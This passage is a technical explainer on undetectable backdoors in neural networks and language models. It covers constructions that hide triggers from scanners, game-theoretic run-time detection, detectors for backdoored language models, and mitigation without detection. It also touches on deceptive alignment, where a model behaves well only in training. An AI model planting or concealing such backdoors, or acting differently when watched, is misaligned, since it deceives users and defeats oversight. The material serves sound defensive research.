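Later researchers tried to extend the white-box result beyond networks with a single random layer. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) covered the widest range of models and used the strongest tool, a method of scrambling programs called indistinguishability obfuscation. The attacker converts a network into a circuit of logical operations, adds the backdoor, scrambles the circuit and converts the result back into a network. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them a scrambled version came from.

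Goldwasser and colleagues had considered this obfuscation tool and judged its guarantee too weak to give white-box undetectability by itself, because a backdoored model and an honest one compute different functions. Bogdanov and colleagues note that in Kalavasis and colleagues' version, the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits too. Cryptographers have good reasons to believe that such obfuscation is possible, but it remains far too slow for practical use.

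*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, May 2026) describes an attack on the kind of image classifiers that people download. The attack starts from a finished, honestly trained classifier and changes only its last layers, adding a faint signal along secret sparse directions and covering it with random noise. A trigger pattern, spread thinly over the picture, activates the signal, and the altered layers pass it on to the attacker's chosen class. The proof compares this model with a reference model that has the added noise but not the signal, and telling the two apart is again a sparse PCA problem.

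The researchers tested three kinds of network on three image datasets, with ten runs of each combination. On CIFAR-10, the trigger succeeded 93.5 to 99.6% of the time. On German traffic signs, which have 43 classes, it succeeded 61 to 75% of the time and varied widely between runs. Three published scanners had a mean advantage of 0.12 in telling the backdoored models from the reference models. This figure overstates their performance because it averages the size of each gap and ignores its direction, so a scanner also counts as having an advantage when it flags more clean models than backdoored ones. With the directions kept, the mean is about 0.05, and nearly all of that comes from one scanner, UNICORN. In its best result, UNICORN flagged five of ten backdoored traffic-sign models and none of the ten clean ones.

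A much simpler check, based on accuracy on ordinary test pictures, would have done better on some of the networks. On CIFAR-10, the reference version of a common design called ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 86.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, while the backdoored version had 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3. If the scores follow a bell curve, flagging every model that scores below 85% would catch about 94% of the backdoored models and almost none of the others, an advantage of more than 0.9. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the advantage approaches zero as the layers get wider and gives no figure for a network of any particular size. The check would hardly work on the vision transformer, an image model of the same general type as today's language models, because the backdoor lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 97.5% to 97.3%.

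An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Choudhary and colleagues briefly retrained the last layers of backdoored networks on a few hundred clean images. The trigger's success rate fell from 80% to 3% for ResNet-18 on images of house numbers, but it stayed above 99% for two of the three networks on CIFAR-10.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, May 2026) describes an attack that uses a direction the network has already learned. Any network that distinguishes two classes, such as two kinds of white blood cell, represents them differently, so some direction leads from one to the other. The attacker strengthens the network's response along this direction, then computes a faint pattern that pushes pictures of the first class toward the second. Across 16 pairs of classes, the pattern worked 85 to 100% of the time. In several cases it worked nearly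 as well on the unmodified network. It made one network classify cars as trucks 91% of the time before the attacker changed the weights and 95% afterward. With the blood cells, however, changing the weights raised the success rate on one network from 0 to 89%.

Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that no practical test can detect the change. They argue that a trained network already has many strong directions that reflect real features of the data, so one more doesn't stand out. But their secret direction is not random, and they concede that a defender could estimate it. The scanner Neural Cleanse flagged none of the 16 backdoors, which shows only that the backdoors evade that scanner.

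### A backdoor that unlimited computing power cannot find

In all the proofs described so far, a defender with unlimited computing time could find the secret by searching for it. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues published a construction that withstands even this defender. It is statistically undetectable, meaning the backdoored and honest models follow almost the same probability distribution.

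Their models begin with a layer that compresses n input values into m numbers by multiplying them by a matrix A of random weights, which stays frozen during training. This compression roughly preserves the distances between inputs, so the later layers can still learn from the compressed values. Those layers can be trained without restriction, provided they don't stretch or shrink distances too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, like the brightness values of pixels.

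The backdoor is a list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. Adding z to an input changes every value but barely changes the first layer's output, so the model's final output stays nearly the same. The backdoor's owner can therefore produce pairs of different inputs that the model treats as alike. In the other constructions, the trigger changes the model's answer. This backdoor could still do damage, for example in a system that decides whether two pictures match.

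There are 2^n possible lists and only m numbers to bring close to zero, so almost every honest random matrix also has such a list. No efficient algorithm can find it, assuming the lattice problems are hard. The attacker avoids the search by choosing z first and then drawing a matrix to fit. A defender with unlimited time could find a suitable list in the backdoored model, but also in an honest one, and so would learn almost nothing. A slight difference remains because the attacker's method is more likely to produce matrices that have many such lists.

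Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the two kinds of model is at most about √(m/n). They measure the backdoor's strength by how much closer together its owner can bring two outputs than any efficient outsider can, and this grows roughly as 2^(n/m). Ignoring constants, logarithms and some other factors gives these values:

| n/m | Distance | Correct verdicts by the best possible detector | Strength |
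|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 | 61% | about 1 million |
| 100 | 0.10 | 55% | about 10^30 |

At a distance of 0.22, a detector with a false-positive rate of 5% could have a true-positive rate of up to 27%. A detector can easily get some of this advantage by adding up the squares of the first layer's weights, because the sum is slightly lower in a backdoored model. At n/m = 100, the shift is about 0.07 standard deviations, which is too small to be useful for judging one model. But a customer with 1,000 independently trained models from the same supplier could pool the sums and see a shift of more than two standard deviations.

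The full bound on the strength also divides by √(nm) and by the distortion in the later layers, which the table leaves out. If the first layer compresses 10,000 values into 500, the strength falls from a million to about 470. The type of unit the researchers use can multiply the distortion by 100 for each layer, at its usual setting, so with two such layers the bound drops below 1 and guarantees nothing. Compressing the same 10,000 values into 100 leaves a strength of about 10^27, which keeps the bound above 1 for up to 13 such layers.

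The researchers' demonstration, which they present only as a proof of concept, is well outside this range. Its first layer compresses pictures of clothing from 784 pixels to 256 numbers, a ratio of about 3. In separate tests on a single layer with 100 inputs, the planted list brought the output 200 to 400 million times closer to zero than the best result from three methods available to outsiders. That backdoor is too strong for the statistical proof to cover. Bogdanov and colleagues think it may still be undetectable for any efficient algorithm, but they leave the question open.

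### Compared with which honest model?

In every result of this kind, "undetectable" means undetectable compared with some honest model, so the result may not hold against a defender who knows more about what an honest model should look like.

| Construction | Honest model in the comparison | What might expose the backdoor anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | The same model without the signature check | Reading the weights |
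| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | The same training with honest random numbers | Proof of how the trainer drew the random numbers |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | An obfuscated honest network | The obfuscation, if honest suppliers don't use it |
| Choudhary and colleagues | The original network with noise added | The original weights, or a loss of accuracy |
| Eggen and colleagues (conjecture) | A normally trained network that the defender doesn't have | Clean networks trained in the same way |
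| Bogdanov and colleagues | The same training with an honest random first layer | Proof of how the trainer drew the random numbers |

The comparison is most natural for random features, where the honest algorithm draws its first layer at random. It is most open to dispute in Choudhary and colleagues' work, because people don't normally add noise to a finished classifier before publishing it. Eggen and colleagues object that the reference is no longer a naturally occurring model.

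Choudhary and colleagues anticipated the objection. They argue that the noise leaves the classifier's answers unchanged, so the noisy version has no backdoor and a sound detector must pass it. A detector that can't tell the noisy version from the backdoored one must then pass both. In their tests, the noisy and original versions agreed on between 97.2% and nearly 100% of the pictures, so the premise holds approximately. The argument works for a detector that has to decide whether a model contains a backdoor, but not for one that has to decide whether someone has tampered with the model, because that detector should flag the noisy version too.

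A defender who has the original weights can answer the second question by subtraction. Suppose a final layer has 512 inputs and 10 classes, and therefore 5,120 weights, and the attacker altered the weights for three classes. Subtracting the original from an honest copy gives 5,120 zeros. Subtracting it from the backdoored copy gives 3,584 zeros and 1,536 small random-looking numbers, all in three columns. The defender then knows that someone changed the model and which weights they changed.

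The subtraction doesn't show whether the random-looking numbers conceal a secret direction. Detecting that direction is still the sparse PCA problem, and the proof holds even if the defender knows the original weights. But a defender who has the original can use it instead of the altered copy. The attack is therefore weak against a popular public model, whose original weights thousands of people may hold. It is much stronger when the attacker trained the classifier and never released the clean version. Eggen and colleagues likewise limit their attack to defenders who neither have a clean model nor can train one.

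### What the proofs cover in language models

None of the white-box proofs covers language models as companies train them today. The random-feature constructions and Bogdanov and colleagues' networks need a first layer that keeps the weights the trainer first drew, but training a language model adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether an undetectable backdoor planted in the random starting weights could survive ordinary training. Choudhary and colleagues proved their result for the last layers of a classifier, and they don't know whether suitable triggers exist for text. Kalavasis and colleagues cover language models, but only obfuscated ones.

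*Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), by Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, describes a backdoor with a weaker guarantee. It uses cryptographic operations built into a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient defender can find an input that triggers this backdoor, even with white-box access, but the backdoor isn't fully undetectable to someone who examines the weights.

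The signature construction comes closest to a result about commercial language models. Goldwasser and colleagues proved their result for models that output a class or a number, but the idea carries over to an online chatbot. The supplier could use ordinary software to check each prompt for a signature before the model receives it, instead of building the check into the network. A customer who can only send prompts therefore can't rule out a backdoor, however many prompts they try. For a defender who has the weights of a normally trained language model, nobody has proved either that every efficient scan must fail or that one must succeed.

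## Catching the trigger when it is used

The undetectability proofs apply to a defender who has a finished model but no particular input to examine. A defender who checks each input as it arrives has more information, because any input that activates the backdoor contains the trigger. Christiano and colleagues (ITCS 2025) analyze this run-time detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. In their game, a single publicly known method catches almost every trigger if the attacker can't choose the trigger, the backdoored model rarely behaves differently from the original, and the defender has unlimited computing time. If the defender's time is limited, the attacker can win, at least when the model is complex enough to carry out cryptographic computations.

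### The moves

Both players work with a fixed class of functions that answer 0 or 1, such as all the networks of a certain size that refuse or approve a loan. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's detection method, chooses a distribution of inputs D and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but it may disagree with f on at most a share ε of the inputs from D.
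4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender must accept the first pair and reject the second.

The defender has white-box access to the function and can evaluate it on more inputs drawn from D, but has no copy of the original. The defender's confidence is the probability of winning against the best possible attacker, and random guessing gives a confidence of one half. If the attacker can't find an f* that follows the rules, the defender wins. Because the attacker chooses f* directly, the results apply to every way of inserting a backdoor, including editing the weights by hand.

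### Why chance has to draw the trigger

Defense would be hopeless if the attacker could choose the trigger. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that the attacker would look for two functions that agree on most inputs and use an input on which they differ as the trigger. The defender would then have no way to tell which function was the original and which was the altered version.

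Even if the trigger is random, detecting it can become impossible when the attacker sees it before choosing the original function. Suppose that all inputs are equally likely and that each function in the class answers 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. The attacker can choose an original function that answers 1 on the trigger and a backdoored function that answers 1 on some other random input. The two functions disagree on only those two inputs. Whether the defender receives the original or the backdoored function, it answers 1 on one random input and comes with an unrelated random input, so the defender can only guess which function it is.

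Under the actual rules, the same class is easy to defend. The attacker must choose the original function before the trigger is drawn at random. Almost always, the only function in the class that then changes the answer on the trigger is the one that answers 1 there. The defender can therefore reject any input on which the function answers 1, which an honest function hardly ever does on a random input.

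### How flexible the class is

The defender's prospects depend on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labeling them with 0s and 1s, some function in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

A simple class of rules approves a loan if the applicant's income is above some threshold. Some threshold will approve any single applicant and another will refuse them, but no threshold approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer one, so the class has VC dimension d = 1. The class of rules that approve incomes between two limits has d = 2. These rules can approve or refuse two applicants in any combination, but none can approve the poorest and richest of three applicants while refusing the one in between. For neural networks, ARC puts the VC dimension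 at roughly the number of weights.

A high VC dimension helps the attacker because the defender may be unable to infer the function's answer on one input from its answers on others. If a class shatters 1,000 inputs, the attacker can spread D over them, label them at random to get f, and flip only the trigger's label to get f*. The defender sees a random labeling whether it is given f or f*. The two functions disagree on about one input in a thousand. If the rules require less disagreement than this, the attacker has to make each of these inputs rarer and give the remaining probability to an input where the backdoor can't work, so the attack succeeds less often.

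Christiano and colleagues proved that the best achievable confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ stands for a constant factor that the formula doesn't specify. Their full proof shows that the defender can reach at least 1 − 15dε and that the attacker can hold the defender to 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, except that neither figure falls below one half. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, this gives:

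| Disagreement rate ε | dε | Confidence if the constant is 1 | Confidence with the proved constants | Examples per relearned copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.001 | 99.9% | 98.5 to 99.95% | 200,000 |
| One in a hundred | 10 | 50% | 50% | 20 |

The last column refers to the defense that achieves the guarantee.

### Relearn, then vote

The defender wants to know how the original function would have answered the input in hand. The suspect function agrees with the original almost everywhere, so the defender can use it as a teacher:

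- draw a small sample of ordinary inputs and label them with the suspect function's answers;
- learn a new function from this sample and use it to predict the answer on the input in hand;
- repeat this many times with fresh samples;
- reject the input if more than half of the predictions differ from the suspect function's answer.

The samples have to be large enough to learn from but small enough to miss the attacker's altered answers. At a disagreement rate of one in a million, a sample of 200,000 has at most a 20% chance of containing an altered answer. Most of the copies therefore learn from clean examples and outvote the others. At a rate of one in a hundred, a sample can have only 20 examples if the risk is to stay that low, which is far too few to learn a function from a class with a VC dimension of 1,000.

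Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved in 1994 that a suitable prediction method, given m − 1 examples, errs at most d/m of the time, which is 0.5% in the first case. After the vote, the proof limits false alarms to 1% of ordinary inputs and missed triggers to 2%, plus a term that shrinks as the number of copies grows. Reducing this term to 0.1% takes 1,382 copies. The real rates may be much lower than these limits. However, the prediction method takes exponential time.

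Within this game, the theorem refutes the claim that every known detector has some backdoor that evades it. The attacker knows the method and designs f* against it, but can't know which random examples the defender will draw, a kind of secret that Kerckhoffs's rule allows. The method needs only the suspect function's outputs, so a customer with black-box access could in principle use it.

### Copies of language models

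In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) ran what amounts to the relearning step on language models. They used distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". They trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger made of common words, and the teachers did so 99 to 100% of the time. Students trained on text or number sequences that the teachers had written, without examples of the backdoor, refused 0 to 3% of the time, about as often as models that had never learned from the teachers.

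The result changed when the students also learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word. With ordinary text prompts, they then refused 19 to 85.5% of triggering requests. A defender who trains a copy of a language model should therefore use only the original's sampled answers, even though its full probabilities would make the copy more faithful.

In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) made triggers common in the sample, putting one in 5% of the 3,000 prompts used to train each student. The students refused 95 to 97% of the time when the trigger was at the end of the prompt, and 16 to 79% of the time, depending on the model family, when it was at a random position. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities as well as its text, but in one family, students trained only on the text still refused 62% of the time when the trigger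 came at the end. At a disagreement rate of 5%, the theorem's defense would allow only four examples per copy, so a sample of 3,000 is far outside its range.

A practical detector can start from a public model instead of relearning from scratch. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a public model to reproduce a suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then measured how much the two models differed on other prompts. One suspect model produced a Voldemort quotation when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. For that model, the difference was 204 standard deviations above the ordinary level on triggering prompts and about 4 on prompts that nearly matched the trigger. A backdoor that required two conditions at once was harder to distinguish, with a difference of 7 standard deviations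 on triggering prompts and about 4 on near misses.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the method and trained the suspect model to stay close to the public model's internal activity. This attacker could not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. But the researchers designed the attacker themselves, and it didn't know the defender's prompts. It also followed only one strategy, whereas the theorem's guarantee covers every strategy within its rules.

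### Averaging over nearby models

Christiano and colleagues offer a second method, in which the defender "squints" at the suspect function by picking a random function from its neighborhood, with closer functions more likely to be picked. The defender rejects the input if the two functions give different outputs for it. The neighborhood must be small enough that its functions are mostly accurate, yet large enough to be nearly the same whether it is centered on f or f*. The guarantee is weaker than the first method's by only a logarithmic factor. With a VC dimension of 1,000, a disagreement rate of one in a million and a constant of 1, the confidence would be about 99.3% instead of 99.9%.

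This method needs one draw instead of many relearned copies. A defender could approximate it for a neural network by slightly varying the existing weights. The researchers consider this more promising against real backdoors than relearning, partly because it might also reveal odd behavior already in the original.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) describe a similar detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. It repeatedly varies a model's weights around their trained values and records how well each variant reproduces the original model's answers to the incoming input and to a set of trusted inputs. If the model processes the incoming input in the usual way, the variants' errors on it should rise and fall with their errors on the trusted inputs, whereas the errors should be largely unrelated if the answer comes from a separate trigger mechanism.

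On language models with 2 billion and 8 billion weights, the new detector's AUC was at least 0.98 for every backdoor tested. One backdoor activated when a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. TED, the layer-by-layer detector described earlier, had an AUC of 0.76 on it. Another model had been trained so that its internal activity looked alike with and without the trigger. On that model, TED's AUC was 0.91 and the new detector's was 1.00. But that training targeted detectors that examine internal activity, so the result doesn't show how the new detector would do against an attacker who had designed the backdoor to evade it.

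The method also takes more computation than reading a model's internal activity once per input, because it has to compute many variants. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a monitor that needs less computation. On image classifiers, the method was much weaker when the attacker had poisoned only 0.1% of the training data. Its average score was 0.63, compared with 0.93 when 5% was poisoned, on a scale where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 is perfect.

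### When the defender's time is limited

An efficient defender must finish in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n and of 1/δ, where δ is the permitted chance of losing. In return, the attacker must keep ε below a similar limit. A class is efficiently learnable, in the sense Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, if a fast algorithm can use random labeled examples to find a function that is probably approximately correct. Using such an algorithm in the relearn-and-vote method makes the whole defense efficient, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

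The reverse doesn't hold. In a class of 2^n functions with random outputs, any two functions will almost certainly disagree on about half the inputs. So the attacker can't find a backdoored function close enough to the original, and the defender can win by accepting every input. Yet no efficient algorithm can learn such functions from examples. The example is contrived, but it shows that a defender doesn't always have to relearn the function.

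Christiano and colleagues proved that, under two cryptographic assumptions, efficient defense is impossible for polynomial-size circuits. A circuit is a network of logical operations, and its size is polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Such circuits can compute essentially anything that a neural network of practical size can.

The attacker uses two tools, indistinguishability obfuscation and a puncturable pseudorandom function. Indistinguishability obfuscation, the scrambling method described earlier, hides which of two equivalent programs someone started from. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to build it from well-studied hardness assumptions. A puncturable pseudorandom function has a secret key, which a program can use to compute outputs that look random to anyone without the key. The key's owner can also "puncture" it at one input. The punctured key still gives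 the right output for every other input, but an efficient observer who has only the punctured key can't tell what the output at the missing input should be.

The original function is an obfuscated program containing the full key. The backdoored one is an obfuscated program containing a key punctured at the trigger, plus a stored answer for the trigger, which is the opposite of the right one. The proof goes from the first program to the second in two steps:

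1. Replace the full key with the punctured key and store the right answer for the missing input. The program still computes the same function, so the obfuscation hides the change.
2. Flip the stored answer. The rest of the program doesn't reveal which answer is right, so an efficient defender can't notice this change either.

The defender therefore can't do noticeably better than a coin toss, even when given the full program and the trigger. With 128-bit inputs, the two programs disagree on about one input in 3 × 10^38. At that rate, a defender with unlimited time would win almost every game, so the attacker's advantage comes entirely from the limit on the defender's computing time.

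This is a worst-case result about deliberately obfuscated programs. It doesn't show that an ordinary trained network hides its triggers so well, and Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison data can't use this method. Hilton (2024) pointed out in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* that a defender who had the attacker's secret key could win simply by using it to compute the right answer and comparing that with the program's answer.

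### Reading the path through a decision tree

With decision trees, a defender can do better by looking at how the function reaches its answer. A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions about the input, where each answer leads to another question or to a leaf with the final output. Suppose all inputs are equally likely. The defender counts the different questions on the input's path to a leaf and rejects the input if there are too many.

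A leaf behind k different questions receives a share of 2^(−k) of all inputs. In an honest tree with 1,000 leaves, the leaves that each receive less than one input in 100,000 together receive less than 1%, so a random input seldom reaches a leaf that deep. A backdoored tree has to send the trigger to such a leaf. The original and backdoored trees give different answers on every input that follows the trigger's path in both, so the two paths together must contain enough questions to make these inputs rare.

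For example, if the trees disagree on fewer than one input in 10 billion, the two paths must have at least 34 questions in total. At least 99% of the time, the original path has at most 16 questions, so the backdoored path has at least 18. A defender who rejects every input with a path of 17 questions or more will catch the trigger in these cases and wrongly reject at most 1% of ordinary inputs.

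This takes no longer than using the tree once and requires no other inputs, whereas any method that learns the tree has to examine many examples. Researchers don't know whether an efficient algorithm can learn such trees from random examples alone, although one exists for a learner who can choose the inputs.

Christiano and colleagues call a defense of this kind mechanistic. They leave open how far it extends, including whether an efficient defense exists for Boolean formulas, which combine true-or-false inputs with AND, OR and similar operations. Under a standard hardness assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn these formulas, so a defense would probably have to use their structure.

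A defender can't always catch the trigger by looking for an operation that receives an unusual combination of values. In an example by Thomas Read, the backdoored formula differs from the original on a single input, but on random inputs every operation receives every combination of values at least an eighth of the time. After some rewriting, the same formula contains a part that is true only when all but one of the input variables have specific values. With 30 variables, this part would be true for about one in 537 million random inputs, so an alarm on it would catch the trigger. A defender may therefore have to rewrite a formula before its structure helps them detect a trigger, and nobody has found a general way to do this.

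The broader research program has made little progress on the question. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that nobody has managed to turn the idea of detecting answers produced "for the wrong reasons" into a precise mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set this work aside for now.

### How random is a real trigger?

Few attackers use a randomly chosen trigger. Gu and colleagues chose a yellow square, and someone who backdoors a language model may choose a password. But some attacks do resemble the game. If an attacker wants a face-recognition lock to admit a particular accomplice, the trigger has to be the accomplice's face, and the attacker can't swap it for one that would be easier to hide in the model.

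Relearning depends heavily on the trigger being drawn at random. Copies that err on 0.5% of inputs might all make the same mistakes on the same inputs. If the trigger is one of those inputs, the copies will agree with the backdoored function and the trigger will go undetected. A random trigger is unlikely to be one of them, but an attacker who could choose the trigger would look for one.

A yellow square or a password causes a different problem, because ordinary inputs don't contain it and the theorem doesn't guarantee how the copies will answer inputs unlike those in D. The copies may still do well, since a network that has never seen a yellow square on a stop sign will probably still recognize the sign. The detector built by Haselhorst and colleagues relies on the same lack of exposure. But whether the copies do well has to be tested, and the answer may vary by trigger.

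In one respect, the game is harder for the defender than real life. The game's trigger comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, so a filter that catches unusual inputs, such as strange passwords, would be useless. Such a filter might work well in practice.

The requirement of a low disagreement rate is easier to meet, because a long random password almost never turns up by accident. The difficulty is the size of modern models. If a language model with 8 billion weights had a VC dimension of 8 billion, the proved guarantee would beat a coin toss only at disagreement rates below one in 240 billion, and each copy would need at least 48 billion examples. ARC acknowledges that bounds based on VC dimension are notoriously weak for neural networks, which usually learn from far fewer examples than the bounds suggest. A real defense might do much better, but the theorem doesn't establish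 how much better.

ARC uses the random trigger to represent whatever makes a real backdoored model different from an honest one. The backdoored model could be one that learned by itself to behave well only during training. An attacker with no constraints always wins, but any particular constraint may be unrealistic, so ARC suggests other versions of the game. The attacker might choose the trigger freely as long as it meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check, or might have limited computing power. The original function might have to come from training on a dataset, or the defender might see a record of the attacker's computations.

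Christiano and colleagues compare run-time detection to an extra move for the defender. This is almost literally true of relearning, because the system could always return the copies' majority answer instead of raising an alarm. The defender would then have replaced the suspect model after the attacker had finished with it. In the game, even an attacker who could later alter the model again would gain nothing, because the guarantee covers every permitted f*. But the defender would have to train a new set of copies after each update.

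## Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who only wants safe answers doesn't need to know whether a model contains a backdoor. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved that for some kinds of data a defender can neutralize any backdoor in a sufficiently accurate model, even an undetectable one. Two of them, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, also worked on the 2022 paper that introduced undetectable backdoors. The 2024 method builds on work from the 1980s and 1990 on getting reliable answers from unreliable programs.

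### An adding machine that makes mistakes

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. A user who wants x + y can pick a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results, so that u cancels out. With n = 10,000, x = 2,600, y = 3,100 and u = 9,000, the program should return 1,600, then 4,100, then 5,700, the right sum.

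If the errors are independent, all three answers are right with probability 0.85³, or about 61%. This is worse than asking directly, but each new u gives another chance of getting the right answer, whereas repeating the original question always gives the same answer. A user who tries 101 random values of u and takes the majority answer will be wrong only about 1% of the time, without learning which inputs the program gets wrong.

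But an attacker would not scatter the errors at random. Suppose the program adds 1 too many whenever the first number is 2,600. This affects only one addition in 10,000, but it always affects 2,600 + u, so the majority answer would be 5,701. To prevent this, the defender has to disguise the question completely, so that each query on its own is a random input.

A function is randomly self-reducible if someone can work out its value at any input from its values at random inputs. Polynomials have this property. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Neekon Vafa, one of the researchers behind oblivious defense, explains the method for polynomials over a finite number system, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime. The defender draws a random line through the input of interest and queries the model at d + 1 other points on the line, where d is the polynomial's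 degree. Along the line, the polynomial depends on a single variable, so d + 1 values determine its value at every point, including the original input. A polynomial of degree 3 in 100 variables has up to 176,851 coefficients, but the defender needs only four queries to find its value at one input.

If the model is wrong on at most one input in 12, all four outputs are correct at least two-thirds of the time, wherever the attacker has placed the errors. Repeating the procedure and taking the majority result makes a wrong result very unlikely. The defender never needs to run the model on the original input, so a trigger in that input has no effect.

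### What counts as a safe answer

Local mitigation gives a safe answer for one input, while global mitigation produces a clean model. Goldwasser and colleagues define "safe" by comparison with clean models that don't depend on the suspect one, such as those honest training would produce. The method's output must be practically the same as a clean model's, whichever accurate model the attacker supplies. A defender could achieve this by ignoring the suspect model and training a new one, so mitigation must also use far fewer resources than training.

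A safe answer can still be wrong, because the clean model only has to be accurate on average. It may make mistakes on particular inputs, but the attacker can't choose which ones.

The guarantee requires that the suspect model be accurate and that the true labels be close to a function with a suitable structure. The defender can check the first condition on random labeled examples but may have to assume the second. The detectors for image classifiers also relied on an assumption, about how backdoors look inside a network, and attackers violated it by designing different backdoors. An attacker could violate an assumption about the true labels only by changing the facts that the model predicts.

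The attacker's powers also differ from those in the game where the defender relearns the model and takes a vote. In that game, the attacker chose the data and the trigger was drawn at random, whereas here the data are given and the attacker may choose any possible input as the trigger.

### Which data the theorems cover

In each theorem, the inputs are uniformly distributed over their range. The number s controls how rarely the method fails, and τ measures how strongly each term contributes to the true function.

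| True labels are close to | Result | Clean examples, beyond the accuracy check | Queries to the suspect model | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A "τ-heavy" function of n yes-or-no inputs | A clean model | Needed | A fixed power of n, 1/τ and s | For yes-or-no labels, an error rate just over four times the limit for the suspect model |
| A linear function of n numbers | One answer | None | Proportional to s, whatever n is | The permitted error grows by a factor of 20n |
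| A polynomial of degree d in n numbers | One answer | None | Proportional to d × s, whatever n is | The permitted error grows by a factor of 4(80nd²)^d |

Any function of yes-or-no inputs, coded as +1 and −1, is a weighted sum of products of those inputs. For example, the rule "approve the loan if A and B both hold" equals (−1 + A + B + AB)/2, which has four terms with weights of size ½. A function is τ-heavy if every term has a weight of at least τ, ignoring the sign. Shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs are τ-heavy.

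The defender uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds the heavy terms by querying the suspect model. To hide a term from the algorithm or add a false one, an attacker would have to change a weight by more than τ/3, which would make the model wrong too often to meet the accuracy condition. The algorithm therefore returns the same list of terms for every model that meets the condition, except with negligible probability. The defender then discards the suspect model's weights and estimates new ones from clean examples.

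The accuracy condition is strict. With yes-or-no labels, the suspect model may err on at most (τ/12)² of inputs, which is 0.17% for the loan rule. For decision trees with 1,000 input variables and about 10 levels, τ can be as low as 0.002, which lowers the limit to one error in 36 million inputs. Checking that a model meets this limit would take on the order of 100 million labeled examples. The advantage of mitigation is that its running time grows as a fixed power of n, the number of input variables, whereas a standard method for learning such trees from random examples takes roughly n^(log n) steps, or about 10^30 for 1,000 variables.

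For linear functions of ordinary numbers, the defender again queries the model at points on a line through the input. Goldwasser and colleagues found a way to draw two points on one line so that each, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the whole range of inputs. Choosing points evenly along the line would not achieve this, because in high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, half of it is in the outermost 0.7% of the radius. The defender extrapolates from the model's answers at the two points, repeats this with new pairs, and takes the median of the results.

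The two points tend to be close together and far from the input, so extrapolation magnifies small errors. Suppose a model estimates house prices from 100 features. To guarantee an answer within $10,000 of a linear formula, the theorem requires the true prices to be within $5 of that formula, and the model within $5 of the true prices, at least 99% of the time. If the formula is a polynomial of degree 2 instead, both $5 limits shrink to about two millionths of a dollar.

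No method can avoid most of this growth for polynomials. Two polynomials can differ by 1 at the center of a ball and be almost equal nearly everywhere else, so a defender can't tell which is the true one from slightly inaccurate answers at random points.

If the labels follow no pattern, knowing the answers at some inputs doesn't help predict the answers at others. Feldman also proved in 2009 that, without assumptions about how the inputs are distributed, being able to query a labeling function doesn't generally make learning easier. In these cases, mitigation has no general advantage over training a new model.

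### Averaging over nearby inputs

The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues includes a defense that doesn't require detecting the backdoor. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds random bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to each, and averages the model's answers. If the answers range from −1 to 1, moving the input by a distance r changes the average by at most about 3.84r/σ. This bound holds for any model, even a backdoored one, so an input change much smaller than σ can't turn a clear yes into a clear no.

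Averaging also blurs real differences between inputs. To bound the resulting error, the theorem assumes that the right answer is smooth, meaning that it changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. If the inputs are uniformly distributed, the average error then grows by at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of input values. With d = 10,000, L = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, the error grows by at most 0.1, and moving the input by up to 0.03 changes the answer by at most a quarter.

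This would not be enough against the undetectable backdoor in the same paper, whose key may change such an input by about 10. The same protection would require a σ of about 154, and the true function would have to be about 300 times smoother to keep the accuracy loss at 0.1. These are only guarantees, and smoothing may do better in practice. A defender can also measure the smoothed model's accuracy directly.

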